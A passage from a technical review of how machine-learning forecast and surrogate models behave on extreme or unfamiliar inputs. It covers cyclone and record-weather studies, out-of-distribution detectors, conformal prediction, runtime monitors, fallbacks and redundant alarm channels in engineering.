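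The same paper describes LSTMs trained on many rivers in a region as especially promising. Such training should raise the highest flow the model can predict for most rivers, because the data include larger floods from elsewhere. Returning to older physical models would also have a drawback. *Machine Learning for Postprocessing Ensemble Streamflow Forecasts* reports that LSTMs have predicted flows better than those models more often than not, though not necessarily record floods.

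### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

Researchers can test extrapolation directly by withholding extreme events from training. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the whole atmosphere in steps of several hours. They trained it on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

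Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers removed every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the training data, including almost all storms of Category 3 to 5. They made other training sets by removing a random quarter of the data, or by removing strong storms from only one ocean basin. They trained five networks on each training set, from different random starts, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

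| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong storms | About the same |
| Strong storms throughout the tropics | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific only | All the Pacific storms intensify, many well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic only | All the Atlantic storms intensify, many well below 970 hPa |

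The second row shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure in the third. The network trained without strong storms predicted that a storm would weaken if it was already stronger than any in the training data when the forecast started. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. Sun and colleagues point out that nothing in the forecast indicated it was inaccurate. Ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem either, because this network predicted global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms about as well as the others did.

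Training on strong storms in one basin helped the network predict strong storms in another. The version trained without Western Pacific storms matched the fully trained one on 3 of the 13 storms there. However, storms outside the tropics did not help, even though many of them have pressures below 988 hPa. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, so low pressure comes with a different wind pattern. The network needed examples of the same kind of storm. A range check on pressure alone would have been misleading, because the training data already included such low values.

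The experiment was a severe test because it required the network to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5, whereas a new record often exceeds the old one by much less. It also tested only one model, so Sun and colleagues can only suppose that others would fail in the same way. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed the leading physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than worldwide. This is good evidence about cyclones in general, but it does not contradict the experiment, because the newer models' training data still included strong storms.

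### The case that learned models fail on records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested machine-learning models on real record-breaking weather. They divided the world into a grid. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind from 1979 to 2017. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can produce many records in neighbouring cells.

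Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather in 2020, the learned models were mostly more accurate. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times. The learned models predicted too few records, and the more an event exceeded the previous record, the more they underestimated it. The researchers compare this to a soft cap on the forecast at each place.

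The three learned models also tended to err on the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. This is a form of common-cause failure, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

### How choosing extreme days distorts the comparison

Two papers from October 2026 dispute this conclusion, starting from how the three models were trained. Small errors in today's observations grow, so the same observations can be followed by many different outcomes. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of those outcomes. That average is less extreme than the highest outcomes, so the model looks biased when it is judged only on days that turned out extreme.

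*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general and illustrates its scoring method with a normal forecast distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. Suppose that outcomes follow this distribution and that a perfect mean forecast always gives 41 °C.

| Days included | Share of all days | Average temperature (°C) | Apparent error of the forecast (°C) |
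|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Above 41 °C | 50% | 41.8 | −0.8 |
| Above 42 °C | 16% | 42.5 | −1.5 |
| Above 43 °C | 2.3% | 43.4 | −2.4 |
| Above 44 °C | 0.13% | 44.3 | −3.3 |

The forecast never changes, but it appears to get steadily worse on more extreme days, so an error that grows with the size of the record doesn't prove that a model's predictions have a cap. The LSTM's cap, however, can be calculated from its weights without any data on outcomes.

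This effect does not by itself explain why HRES did better. Although HRES is a single physical simulation rather than an average, a simulation drawn at random from the same distribution would also average 41 °C on the days above 43 °C, and its typical error would be larger than that of the mean forecast. HRES must have had another advantage, such as better information about those days, a tendency to predict extremes too often, or scoring against reference data that favoured it.

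To address the selection problem, Zhang and colleagues ran a second test on cases in which the forecast, not the outcome, exceeded the old record. HRES still did better. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a related check on cases where HRES and a learned model both predicted a record, and which one did better depended on the data they treated as truth.

### Which data count as the truth

Thermometers don't cover every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the learned models against ERA5, the reconstruction used to train them, and HRES against its own starting conditions. They also scored HRES and versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted for operational use against the HRES starting conditions, and HRES again scored best.

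Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and evaluated every model against both datasets. The errors below are root-mean-square errors of two-day-ahead forecasts for the same 2020 records.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES starting conditions (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES starting conditions (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
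| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, changing only the reference data moves HRES from worst to best, so the finding that physical forecasts are better on heat records is much weaker than it first appeared. For wind, HRES has the smallest error with either dataset, so that part of the original finding is better supported.

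Even the list of records that occurred differs between datasets. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES starting conditions. Only 317,268 were in both, although many of the others were close in place and time to records in the other dataset. Some of the differences come from mountains and coasts, which the finer grid of HRES represents in more detail.

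### Ensembles and the probability of a record

According to the two October papers, a fairer test uses ensembles, which estimate the probability of a record from many forecasts. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the old record, the estimated probability of a new record is 30 percent. Both papers compare learned ensembles with the European Centre's physical ensemble over land in 2022.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles with a score that covers only the part of a forecast beyond the old record and penalises both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles improved on the physical ensemble by 18 to 34 percent for heat and 34 to 41 percent for cold. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2 to 10 percent for heat and 9 to 17 percent for cold. For wind at two days, three learned ensembles scored 16 to 19 percent better than the physical one, while GenCast-mini,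 a deliberately small model, scored 29 percent worse.

They then considered only events more than two standard deviations beyond the old record, where the standard deviation measures how much each month's extreme varies from year to year. For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage two days ahead grew to 55 to 62 percent. For wind, it shrank at longer lead times, and ten days ahead two of the three models that had done better were nearly 5 percent worse than the physical ensemble. These results rest on few events, with only 28 cases of heat that extreme.

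Much of the gain for heat came from fewer false alarms. For Google's WeatherNext 2, about 99 percent of the improvement in two-day forecasts came from cases in which no record occurred. When heat records did occur, its full forecast was 3 percent worse than the physical ensemble's, and 18 percent worse for the most extreme records. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but a better score from avoiding them is poor evidence that the system will miss fewer deadly heatwaves. The results for extreme cold are stronger, because all four learned ensembles also outperformed the physical ensemble when extreme cold occurred.

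Wessel and colleagues measured missed heat records more directly by counting those that exceeded every forecast in an ensemble. Judged against the HRES starting conditions, 39 to 45 percent of heat records exceeded every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for an operational version of GenCast. A simple statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's share to 9 to 16 percent, about as low as the learned models'. The learned ensembles still gave better probabilities overall than the corrected physical ensemble.

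The learned models' advantage was smaller at 5,778 weather stations, which provide a more independent test. There, 50 to 52 percent of heat records exceeded every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physical ensemble. The learned ensembles therefore gave no probability to about half of the records. Part of this shortfall may arise because a station measures temperature at one point, while the models forecast an average over a grid cell.

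The two papers' findings on the physical ensemble also seem to conflict. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted heat records too rarely, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted the most extreme ones about eight times too often. The papers used different reference data, grids and thresholds, so both findings may be correct. An operator could not tell from these papers whether to raise or lower the warning threshold.

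The results show that some learned models can forecast temperatures beyond local records. They don't establish that the models extrapolate well in every sense, because a temperature that breaks the record in London may be common in Madrid, and a model trained on the whole world has examples from both. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now also testing probabilistic models.

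### What remains open for extreme rainfall

None of these three studies of record-breaking weather tested forecasts of rain, which flood and landslide warnings depend on most. Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall data has substantial regional biases. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested temperature and wind. Wessel and colleagues tested only heat. They note that temperature varies smoothly over space and time, which gives researchers large samples, and that extreme rainfall may be too rare for the same kind of analysis. A model's skill at forecasting record heat is therefore weak evidence of its skill at forecasting record rainfall.

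*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 peer-reviewed studies, excluding preprints such as the two October papers, and finds mixed evidence on heavy rain. In Bangladesh, GraphCast had the lowest average error for rainfall one to three days ahead, but it did worse than two physical models on extreme rain and had a larger share of false alarms. Models with finer grids often did better, and a version of FuXi designed to restore fine detail forecast extreme rainfall worldwide better than HRES.

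The review covers two record storms that learned models forecast with different success. In July 2021, rain in the Chinese province of Henan broke the national hourly record. GraphCast placed the rain more accurately than HRES did but underestimated the total by more, even when the forecast began at the onset of the storm. A river model given this forecast would have put the water in the right valley but underestimated the amount. In 2024, GraphCast and the European Centre's learned model predicted exceptional rain in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the highest value for the region in the training data.

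The researchers who studied the Dubai storm attribute the successful forecast to similar storms elsewhere in the training data. This fits the cyclone experiment, in which training on strong storms in one ocean helped with forecasts in another, but training on different kinds of storm did not. However, the researchers explained the success after the event, and nobody can yet say in advance which record storms have a close enough match in the training data.

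Combining the two kinds of model has the most consistent support in the review. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, researchers used Pangu-Weather's forecast of the large-scale weather to drive a detailed physical model of the region. This extended useful forecasts of rainfall above 400 millimetres from 3 to 8.5 days ahead. The physical model calculates rain from equations that are not capped at the historical record, but it still depends on Pangu-Weather to predict the large-scale weather correctly.

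## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and falling back to a safe answer

The combined forecast for northern China ran a physical model from start to finish. Where a physical model is too slow for that, engineers can use a learned model for ordinary inputs and switch to another method for unfamiliar ones. They need a detector that measures how far an input lies from the training data, and a fallback that gives a safe answer when the detector flags the input.

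### Four measures of unfamiliarity

The simplest detector is a range check, which flags an input if any value is below the lowest or above the highest in the training data. Anyone can verify it, but it checks each value separately.

Checking the range of each input separately can miss an unusual combination of inputs. In an invented database of concrete beams, depths range from 200 to 600 millimetres, with an average of 400 and a standard deviation of 100. Widths range from 150 to 350 millimetres, with an average of 250 and a standard deviation of 50. Deeper beams are usually wider, with a correlation of 0.9 between depth and width. If a designer enters a beam 550 millimetres deep and 175 wide, both values pass the range check, although the database has no beam that is both so deep and so narrow.

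The Mahalanobis distance, D, measures how far an input lies from the average of the data and takes correlations into account. The general formula is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of input values, μ the list of their averages, and S the covariance matrix, a table of how the inputs vary individually and together. For two inputs this becomes

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²),

where a and b are the distances from the two averages in standard deviations and r is the correlation. The designer's beam has a = 1.5 and b = −1.5, so D² is 8.55/0.19, or 45, and D is 6.7. A beam of the same depth but 325 millimetres wide has a D of only 1.5. If the data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 1 percent of them have a D above 3.0, so a threshold of 3.0 would flag the narrow beam and accept the wide one.

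This formula treats the data as a single oval cloud. If a database held only thin slabs and very deep beams, the average size would fall in the empty gap between them, and a beam of that size would have a distance of zero.

The nearest-neighbour distance avoids that problem by comparing the input with individual training examples:

d = √[(difference in depth / 100)² + (difference in width / 50)²],

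where 100 and 50 are the standard deviations. Suppose the closest beam in the database is 450 millimetres deep and 225 wide. It differs from the designer's beam by one standard deviation in each dimension, so d is 1.4. If most beams in the database have a neighbour within 0.3, the designer's beam is clearly unusual. Developers often use the distance to the fifth or tenth closest example, so that one odd specimen can't make a region look familiar. With many inputs the method gets weaker, because even familiar examples lie far apart and an irrelevant input counts as much as an important one.

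The fourth measure is disagreement within an ensemble. If M models give predictions f₁, f₂ and so on, with an average of f̄, their spread s is given by

s² = [(f₁ − f̄)² + (f₂ − f̄)² + …] / (M − 1).

Five models predict 210, 240, 255, 290 and 330 kilonewtons for the narrow beam, with an average of 265 and a standard deviation of 46. If the standard deviation is usually about 10, the system flags the beam. It may miss an error that all the models share, because their predictions would then be close together.

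In *phepy*, Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2025) designed simple tests of detectors, with results that can be plotted. One tests whether a detector recognises that familiar data occupy only a thin band within a high-dimensional space. The deep, narrow beam is a mild case of this problem because it lies beside such a band.

For photographs, distances between raw pixels mean little, so many detectors use features that a neural network has learned. According to the National Academies, this works only if the features represent new objects differently from known ones. If a crack-detection model's features don't distinguish mortar joints from cracks, the detector will classify a joint as familiar. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers that had the same architecture but different training. The classifiers' accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict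 how well the detectors worked. Developers who retrain a model therefore have to retest its detector, even if the model's accuracy has improved.

### Split conformal prediction

A detector flags unfamiliar inputs, while conformal prediction gives each prediction an interval that should contain the true answer a chosen share of the time. Split conformal prediction has five steps.

1. Divide the examples at random into a training set and a calibration set of n examples.
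2. Train the model on the training set only.
3. For each calibration example, calculate a score, usually the absolute difference between the true answer and the prediction.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the permitted share of misses. Call this score q.
5. For a new input, report the prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration beams and α = 10 percent, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 30 kilonewtons and the model predicts 265, the interval runs from 235 to 295.

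The interval contains the true answer with a probability of at least 1 − α, a guarantee that *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models* (2025) applies to surrogates. The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new beam comes from the same source as the 99 calibration beams, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than q. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) notes that the method assumes nothing about the distribution of the data or the structure of the model. The guarantee therefore holds even for a poor model, but the intervals are wide.

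A small database also limits how high the coverage can be set. The position in step 4 cannot exceed n, so α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration beams, the highest possible coverage is 99 percent. A miss rate of 7 in 100,000, the failure probability for an ordinary home or office, would require about 14,000 calibration beams. The 90 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With a particular set of 99, the true coverage could easily be 85 or 94 percent.

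### When the coverage guarantee fails

The rank argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that any of the 100 beams could equally well have been the new one. A foundation slab several metres thick is not exchangeable with laboratory beams. Suppose a model trained and calibrated on beams like the 300-millimetre companion in the Toronto test has a q of 0.2 megapascals. For the 4-metre strip, it would predict about 1.03 megapascals with an interval from 0.83 to 1.23, but the strip failed at 0.365.

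Coverage can also look right even when the method fails completely on a rare group. In this invented example, the new cases have the same mix as the calibration set, so the coverage guarantee holds.

| Beams | New cases | True strength inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980 | 902 | 92% |
| Very deep | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 902 | 90% |

A developer can calibrate separately for the group only if they know about it, and they need at least nine calibration examples from it for 90 percent coverage or 99 examples for 99 percent coverage.

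The National Academies state that developers must calibrate uncertainty to the conditions met after deployment. They can keep recalibrating when outcomes are known quickly. A self-driving car's prediction of where a pedestrian will go can be checked within seconds, and a flood forecast can be checked against the river gauge the next day. Engineers cannot check a predicted interval for a finished building's strength in the same way, because they do not load the building until it collapses.

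### A concrete surrogate inside and outside its range

In the 2026 preprint *A Strut and Tie Neural Network Surrogate for Failure-State Prediction*, Lamsal and Bhandari combine an ensemble with conformal prediction. Their surrogate covers four kinds of concrete member in which forces spread out from a load or support. It imitates a slower program that represents each member as a truss of concrete struts and steel ties and raises the load until a strut or tie fails. The surrogate predicts the failure load factor, which is the failure load divided by a reference load. They generated 750 designs of each kind of member and trained a separate network for each kind.

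A hammerhead pier is a column with a long cap on top, like a letter T. The caps in the study were 6 to 12 metres long and the columns 1.2 to 2.4 metres wide. When a cap was more than about six times as long as its column was wide, the arrangement of struts changed to one that the network could not represent, so the researchers excluded these 210 designs. An 11-metre cap on a 1.4-metre column would therefore pass separate range checks on cap length and column width, even though the network was not trained on anything like it. A rule limiting the ratio to six would catch this design, but engineers could write that rule only because the researchers noticed the pattern.

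To calculate the intervals, they trained ten networks on different random resamples of the data and divided each calibration error by the networks' spread, s. The interval is the average prediction plus or minus q × s, so it is wider where the networks disagree. The multiplier q is set from the calibration ratios, and for 90 percent coverage it was between 2.0 and 2.8. If the errors had been normally distributed with a standard deviation of s, q would have been about 1.64, so the spread understated the errors. The intervals covered 90 percent of the test designs overall and 85 to 95 percent for individual kinds of design.

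They also used the spread to detect unfamiliar designs, with a threshold that flags 5 percent of familiar ones. They tested this detector on designs that fell outside the training ranges by up to 30 percent of each range's width.

| Kind of member | R² inside the ranges | R² at 30% beyond | Designs flagged at 30% beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep beam | 0.964 | 0.359 | 36% |
| Hammerhead pier | 0.983 | 0.700 | 52% |
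| Multi-column bent | 0.994 | 0.528 | 64% |
| Pile cap | 0.957 | 0.581 | 46% |

The flag caught most of these designs in only two of the four kinds, although the abstract claims that it catches the majority overall. About half of the predictions outside the training ranges had no flag, although the preprint describes such predictions as flagged instead of silently wrong. An ordinary range check would have caught every one of these designs, because all of them lay outside the training ranges. The test does not show whether the ensemble catches designs that a range check misses, such as the long cap on a narrow column. The preprint also does not give the coverage of its intervals outside the ranges, where the guarantee no longer applies.

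The earlier version, *A Strut and Tie Neural Network Surrogate for Failure-Load Prediction*, is less informative about safety. It mentions a set of designs outside the training ranges but reports no results for them and includes no flag for such inputs. For familiar inputs, it reports an R² of 0.95 to 0.99 and intervals that covered 91 percent of test designs. It gives a speed-up of about 1,300 times, whereas the later version gives a range from about 15 times to several thousand, depending on the member and the number of designs run at once. The later version also compares the network with seven simpler models instead of one, and the best of them come much closer to matching it.

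For both versions, accuracy means agreement with the slower program. In physical tests, five pier caps carried on average 1.39 times the load that this program predicted. That error is on the safe side, but the intervals do not account for it.

### What detectors cannot see

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and outcome, p(y|x), stays the same. The four detectors above all use only x, so none of them can detect a change in p(y|x) that leaves p(x) unchanged.

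- The model omits a variable. If the database records only the compressive strength of concrete, two concretes with different fracture energies get the same score from any detector.
- The relation changes. After a new reservoir opens upstream, familiar rainfall produces an unfamiliar river flow.
- A fault produces a plausible value. Hodge and colleagues give the example of software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit. At −5 °C, a thermometer set to Fahrenheit sends the number 23, which a program expecting Celsius accepts as a warm day.

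The detector cannot fix these problems, but engineers can address them by measuring the missing variable, comparing past predictions with what happened, or checking one instrument against another.

### Measured detection rates

Few studies report how many wrong answers a monitor stops in a safety-critical task. One of the clearest comes from aviation. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to find the runway in images of the view from a landing aircraft, then added three monitors. The first checks that the aircraft's position and tilt are within the approved limits for landing. The second flags images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges. The third compares the network's internal features with those from correct detections in training.

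They tested the system on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all the images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and tilt | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
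| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors stopped about half of the errors, but they also rejected 41 percent of all the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have stopped 41 percent of the errors. An answer that passed all three monitors was only slightly more reliable than one from the unmonitored network. The test counted a detection as wrong unless it overlapped the true runway closely, so some of these errors were probably minor. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems.

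The results on deliberately damaged images varied widely. With slight random noise, the image-property monitor rejected almost every image, whether the network was right or wrong about it. With moderate frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6 percent of images, and the same monitor stopped only about one in six of those errors, presumably because the blur hardly changed the four properties. The internal-feature monitor stopped only about 6 percent of the errors under the heaviest noise. It depends on the network it monitors, and the noise disrupts both. A monitor's detection rate depends on the kind of unfamiliar input, so a single rate is not enough to describe its performance.

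### Why most flags are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false flags when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 percent of familiar ones, about 98 percent of its flags will be false.

| Inputs | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
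| All | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,090 flags, 4,995 (about 98 percent) are false. For half the flags to be true, the detector would have to flag only about 0.1 percent of familiar inputs, a fiftieth of the present rate. A stricter threshold could achieve that but would usually miss more unfamiliar inputs.

The proportion of false flags depends on where the model is used. If a design firm moves into a new type of building and 1 input in 10 is unfamiliar, only 32 percent of the same detector's flags are false. Lamsal and Bhandari's flag has lower detection rates, and would be false about 99 percent of the time it was raised if 1 input in 1,000 were unfamiliar.

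The detector can still be useful even when a high share of its flags are false. Among inputs it doesn't flag, only about 1 in 19,000 is unfamiliar, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check. Whether this improvement justifies 5,090 flags depends on how much work each one takes. The program behind the concrete surrogate takes at most about 19 milliseconds per design, so it could recalculate all the flagged designs in under two minutes. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 850 hours, even if their attention never lapsed.

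### Choosing a fallback

A physical simulation is the obvious fallback for a surrogate, but it still needs an accurate description of the structure. When Lamsal and Bhandari's program represented five stepped pier caps as plain blocks, it predicted that the steel would rupture in all five, but the concrete had crushed in every laboratory test.

A design-code formula is faster and engineers know its history, but it too is valid only within a certain range. The 2014 American formula overestimated the strength of the 4-metre Toronto strip by a factor of 3.8. A system that switches to such a formula because a slab is unusually deep may replace one dangerous extrapolation with another, so the fallback needs its own range check.

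A conservative bound is a deliberately pessimistic answer, such as the lowest strength found in any comparable test. Using it requires extra concrete or steel, and its safety depends on how closely those tests match the case. The last option is to refer the case to a person, who can inspect a bridge, ask for another measurement or order a laboratory test, but this takes hours or weeks.

A strength model can safely default to a low estimate, but a warning system has no equivalent. Staying silent may leave people in danger, and they would soon ignore an alarm that sounded at every flagged input. In an earthquake, there is no time to consult anyone, but the operator can fall back on a propagation-based method and accept the shorter notice. A landslide operator has more time and could send an observer to the slope, or close a road before deciding whether to evacuate a village. Both operators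 have to choose the fallback in advance.

### A simple monitor that can overrule the model

Engineers cannot verify a large neural network for every input, but they may not have to if a simpler component can reject its output. Dario and colleagues describe such safety monitors at critical decision points, where they let through only states that meet predefined safety rules. Monitors of operating conditions mostly apply explicit rules, so engineers can verify and certify them.

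1. A rule-based check rejects any design outside the approved ranges and ratios.
2. A distance detector rejects unfamiliar combinations.
3. The learned model makes its prediction.
4. A second rule-based check rejects the prediction if it exceeds a physical limit or differs too much from a trusted formula.
5. After any rejection, the system uses the fallback.

Safety then depends on the monitor and the fallback, and the learned model only has to be good enough that rejections are rare. This works only if the model cannot bypass the monitor, the monitor does not rely on the model's own confidence, and the fallback is ready and valid in every situation that can trigger it. Most importantly, the rules must cover the dangerous errors. For example, a strength estimate that is 60 percent too high passes step 4 if the physical limit is twice the true strength and the formula's estimate is also too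 high.

Dario and colleagues note that such rules are hard to write for images, because there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network for finding a runway. Structural engineering has an advantage because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Lamsal and Bhandari's network predicts the force in every strut and tie as well as the failure load. A monitor could check whether the forces at each joint balance the load and whether each member can withstand its force, without using any information about how the network found those forces. By the lower-bound theorem of plasticity, a structure can carry a load if some set of internal forces balances it without exceeding any member's strength, provided the structure can deform enough for the forces to redistribute.

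On familiar designs, the network's forces were out of balance by 1.2 to 1.8 percent of the load, so the monitor would need to correct them before applying the theorem. It would also need to check deformation separately, because concrete can deform only a limited amount.

### Conservative bounds on a failure probability

Engineers also use surrogates to calculate the failure probability itself, because the direct method needs too many simulations. The direct method is to draw loads and material properties at random, run a simulation for each draw, and count the failures. If the failure probability is 7 in 100,000, it takes about 1.4 million runs to produce 100 failures. But if the surrogate overestimates the safety margin for some rare combination of loads and properties, the calculated probability is too low.

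Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, reviews ways to obtain an upper bound instead of a best estimate. One is to run the simulation on a separate random test set, find the surrogate's largest overestimate, and subtract it from every prediction. If the worst overestimate of strength is 40 kilonewtons, the engineer lowers every prediction by 40. The shifted surrogate can still be too high for an input outside the test set, so the full bound is

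failure probability ≤ share of failures according to the shifted surrogate + probability that the shifted surrogate is still too high.

Bousquet gives a general limit for the last term, which holds with confidence 1 − α for a test set of n runs:

(C/n) × ln(n/α), where C is a constant below 6.

With 1,000 runs, 95 percent confidence and C at its maximum of 6, this is 5.9 percent. For a plain shift, the formula for failure-free tests gives a tighter limit of about 3/n, or 0.3 percent, which is still about 40 times the target of 7 in 100,000. Reducing the last term to the target would take more than 40,000 runs of the slow simulation, and the surrogate's own failures would still count toward the same target.

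Engineers can do better if they know some of the physics, for example that the margin always falls as the load rises and always rises with concrete strength. If a simulated beam then survives a load that only 5 percent of cases exceed, with concrete weaker than in 95 percent of cases, it also survives every smaller load with stronger concrete. If load and strength vary independently, that run covers 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, of all cases, so the failure probability is at most 10 percent. Further runs tighten this bound, which does not depend on a surrogate.

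This approach, called monotonicity, weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. Bousquet reports trials with a true failure probability of 5 in 10,000. After 200 steps, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on that probability was about 5 percent of the true value with two inputs, 2.6 times the true value with three, and 9 times with four. The concrete surrogate has nine or ten inputs. The monotonicity assumption can also be false, since making a beam deeper adds both strength and weight.

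Another approach assumes a limit on how fast the margin can change. If the margin is 50 kilonewtons at one depth and can change by at most 2 kilonewtons per millimetre, every depth within 25 millimetres is safe too. For d inputs and n simulation runs, the best guaranteed gap between the bounds shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d − 1)). With ten inputs, halving the gap takes 512 times as many runs. Engineers also need to know the limit itself. Researchers can now calculate one for a neural network, but it applies to the surrogate and not to the simulation it approximates.

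*AK-MCS-C2* (2026) combines conformal prediction with an established method that uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate and adds simulation runs where they are most informative. It uses the calibrated intervals to produce certified bounds on the failure probability and to decide when to stop adding runs. Exchangeability matters here as well, because the algorithm chooses runs near the boundary between safety and failure, so they are not a random sample of the structure's possible conditions. The engineer must also specify how the loads and materials vary. If storms become stronger than that specification allows, the certified bound no longer applies. Bousquet concludes that it is still hard to get adequate guarantees when certifying a failure probability from a surrogate.

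## Redundant sensors, models and load paths

A fallback takes over only after a detector has flagged a problem. Redundancy can also protect against silent failures, because several sensors, models or structural members do the same job at once, so the others still work if one fails unnoticed. Redundancy gives less protection the more often they fail together.

### How voting rules trade missed events for false alarms

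Engineers call each separate source of alarms a channel. For example, a bridge pier's tilt sensor with its own software is one channel. Suppose each channel misses a real event with probability m, raises a false alarm on a quiet day with probability f, and fails independently of the others.

Two channels that err independently each miss an event with probability m and raise a false alarm with probability f. If either channel can trigger the alarm, the system misses an event only when both miss it, with probability m², but it raises a false alarm when either channel does, with probability 1 − (1 − f)², or 2f − f². If both channels must agree, the probability of a miss rises to 2m − m² and the probability of a false alarm falls to f².

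With three channels, the operator can require any two to agree. The system then misses an event when at least two channels miss it. Exactly two can do so in three ways, each with probability m²(1 − m), and all three do so with probability m³. The total is

3m²(1 − m) + m³ = 3m² − 2m³,

and the false-alarm formula is the same with f in place of m. The table uses 1 percent for both m and f.

| Rule | Events missed | False alarms |
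|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | About 4 a year |
| Any one of two | 0.01% | About 7 a year |
| Both of two | 1.99% | One in 27 years |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | One in 9 years |

Letting either of two channels raise the alarm makes missed events a hundred times rarer but nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both to agree has the reverse effect. Requiring any two of three channels to agree reduces both kinds of error compared with a single channel, but needs a third sensor. If one of the three breaks and the operator still requires two votes, both remaining channels must agree, and the system misses nearly twice as many events as a single channel would.

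Majority voting also helps only when each channel is right more often than wrong. If each channel misses 60 percent of a rare kind of event, two-of-three voting misses 65 percent.

### The beta-factor model

Real channels often share a power supply, a data cable or a manufacturer. The beta-factor model divides each channel's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect every channel at once. Engineers usually write β for the shared fraction, but b avoids confusion with the reliability index. When either of two channels can raise the alarm, the probability that both miss an event is

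bm + [(1 − b)m]².

If each channel misses 1 percent of events (m = 0.01) and a tenth of those misses are shared (b = 0.1), the pair misses about 0.11 percent of events. Shared failures contribute 0.1 percent, and independent failures that happen to coincide contribute 0.0081 percent. The pair's miss rate is about eleven times the 0.01 percent expected if the channels were fully independent.

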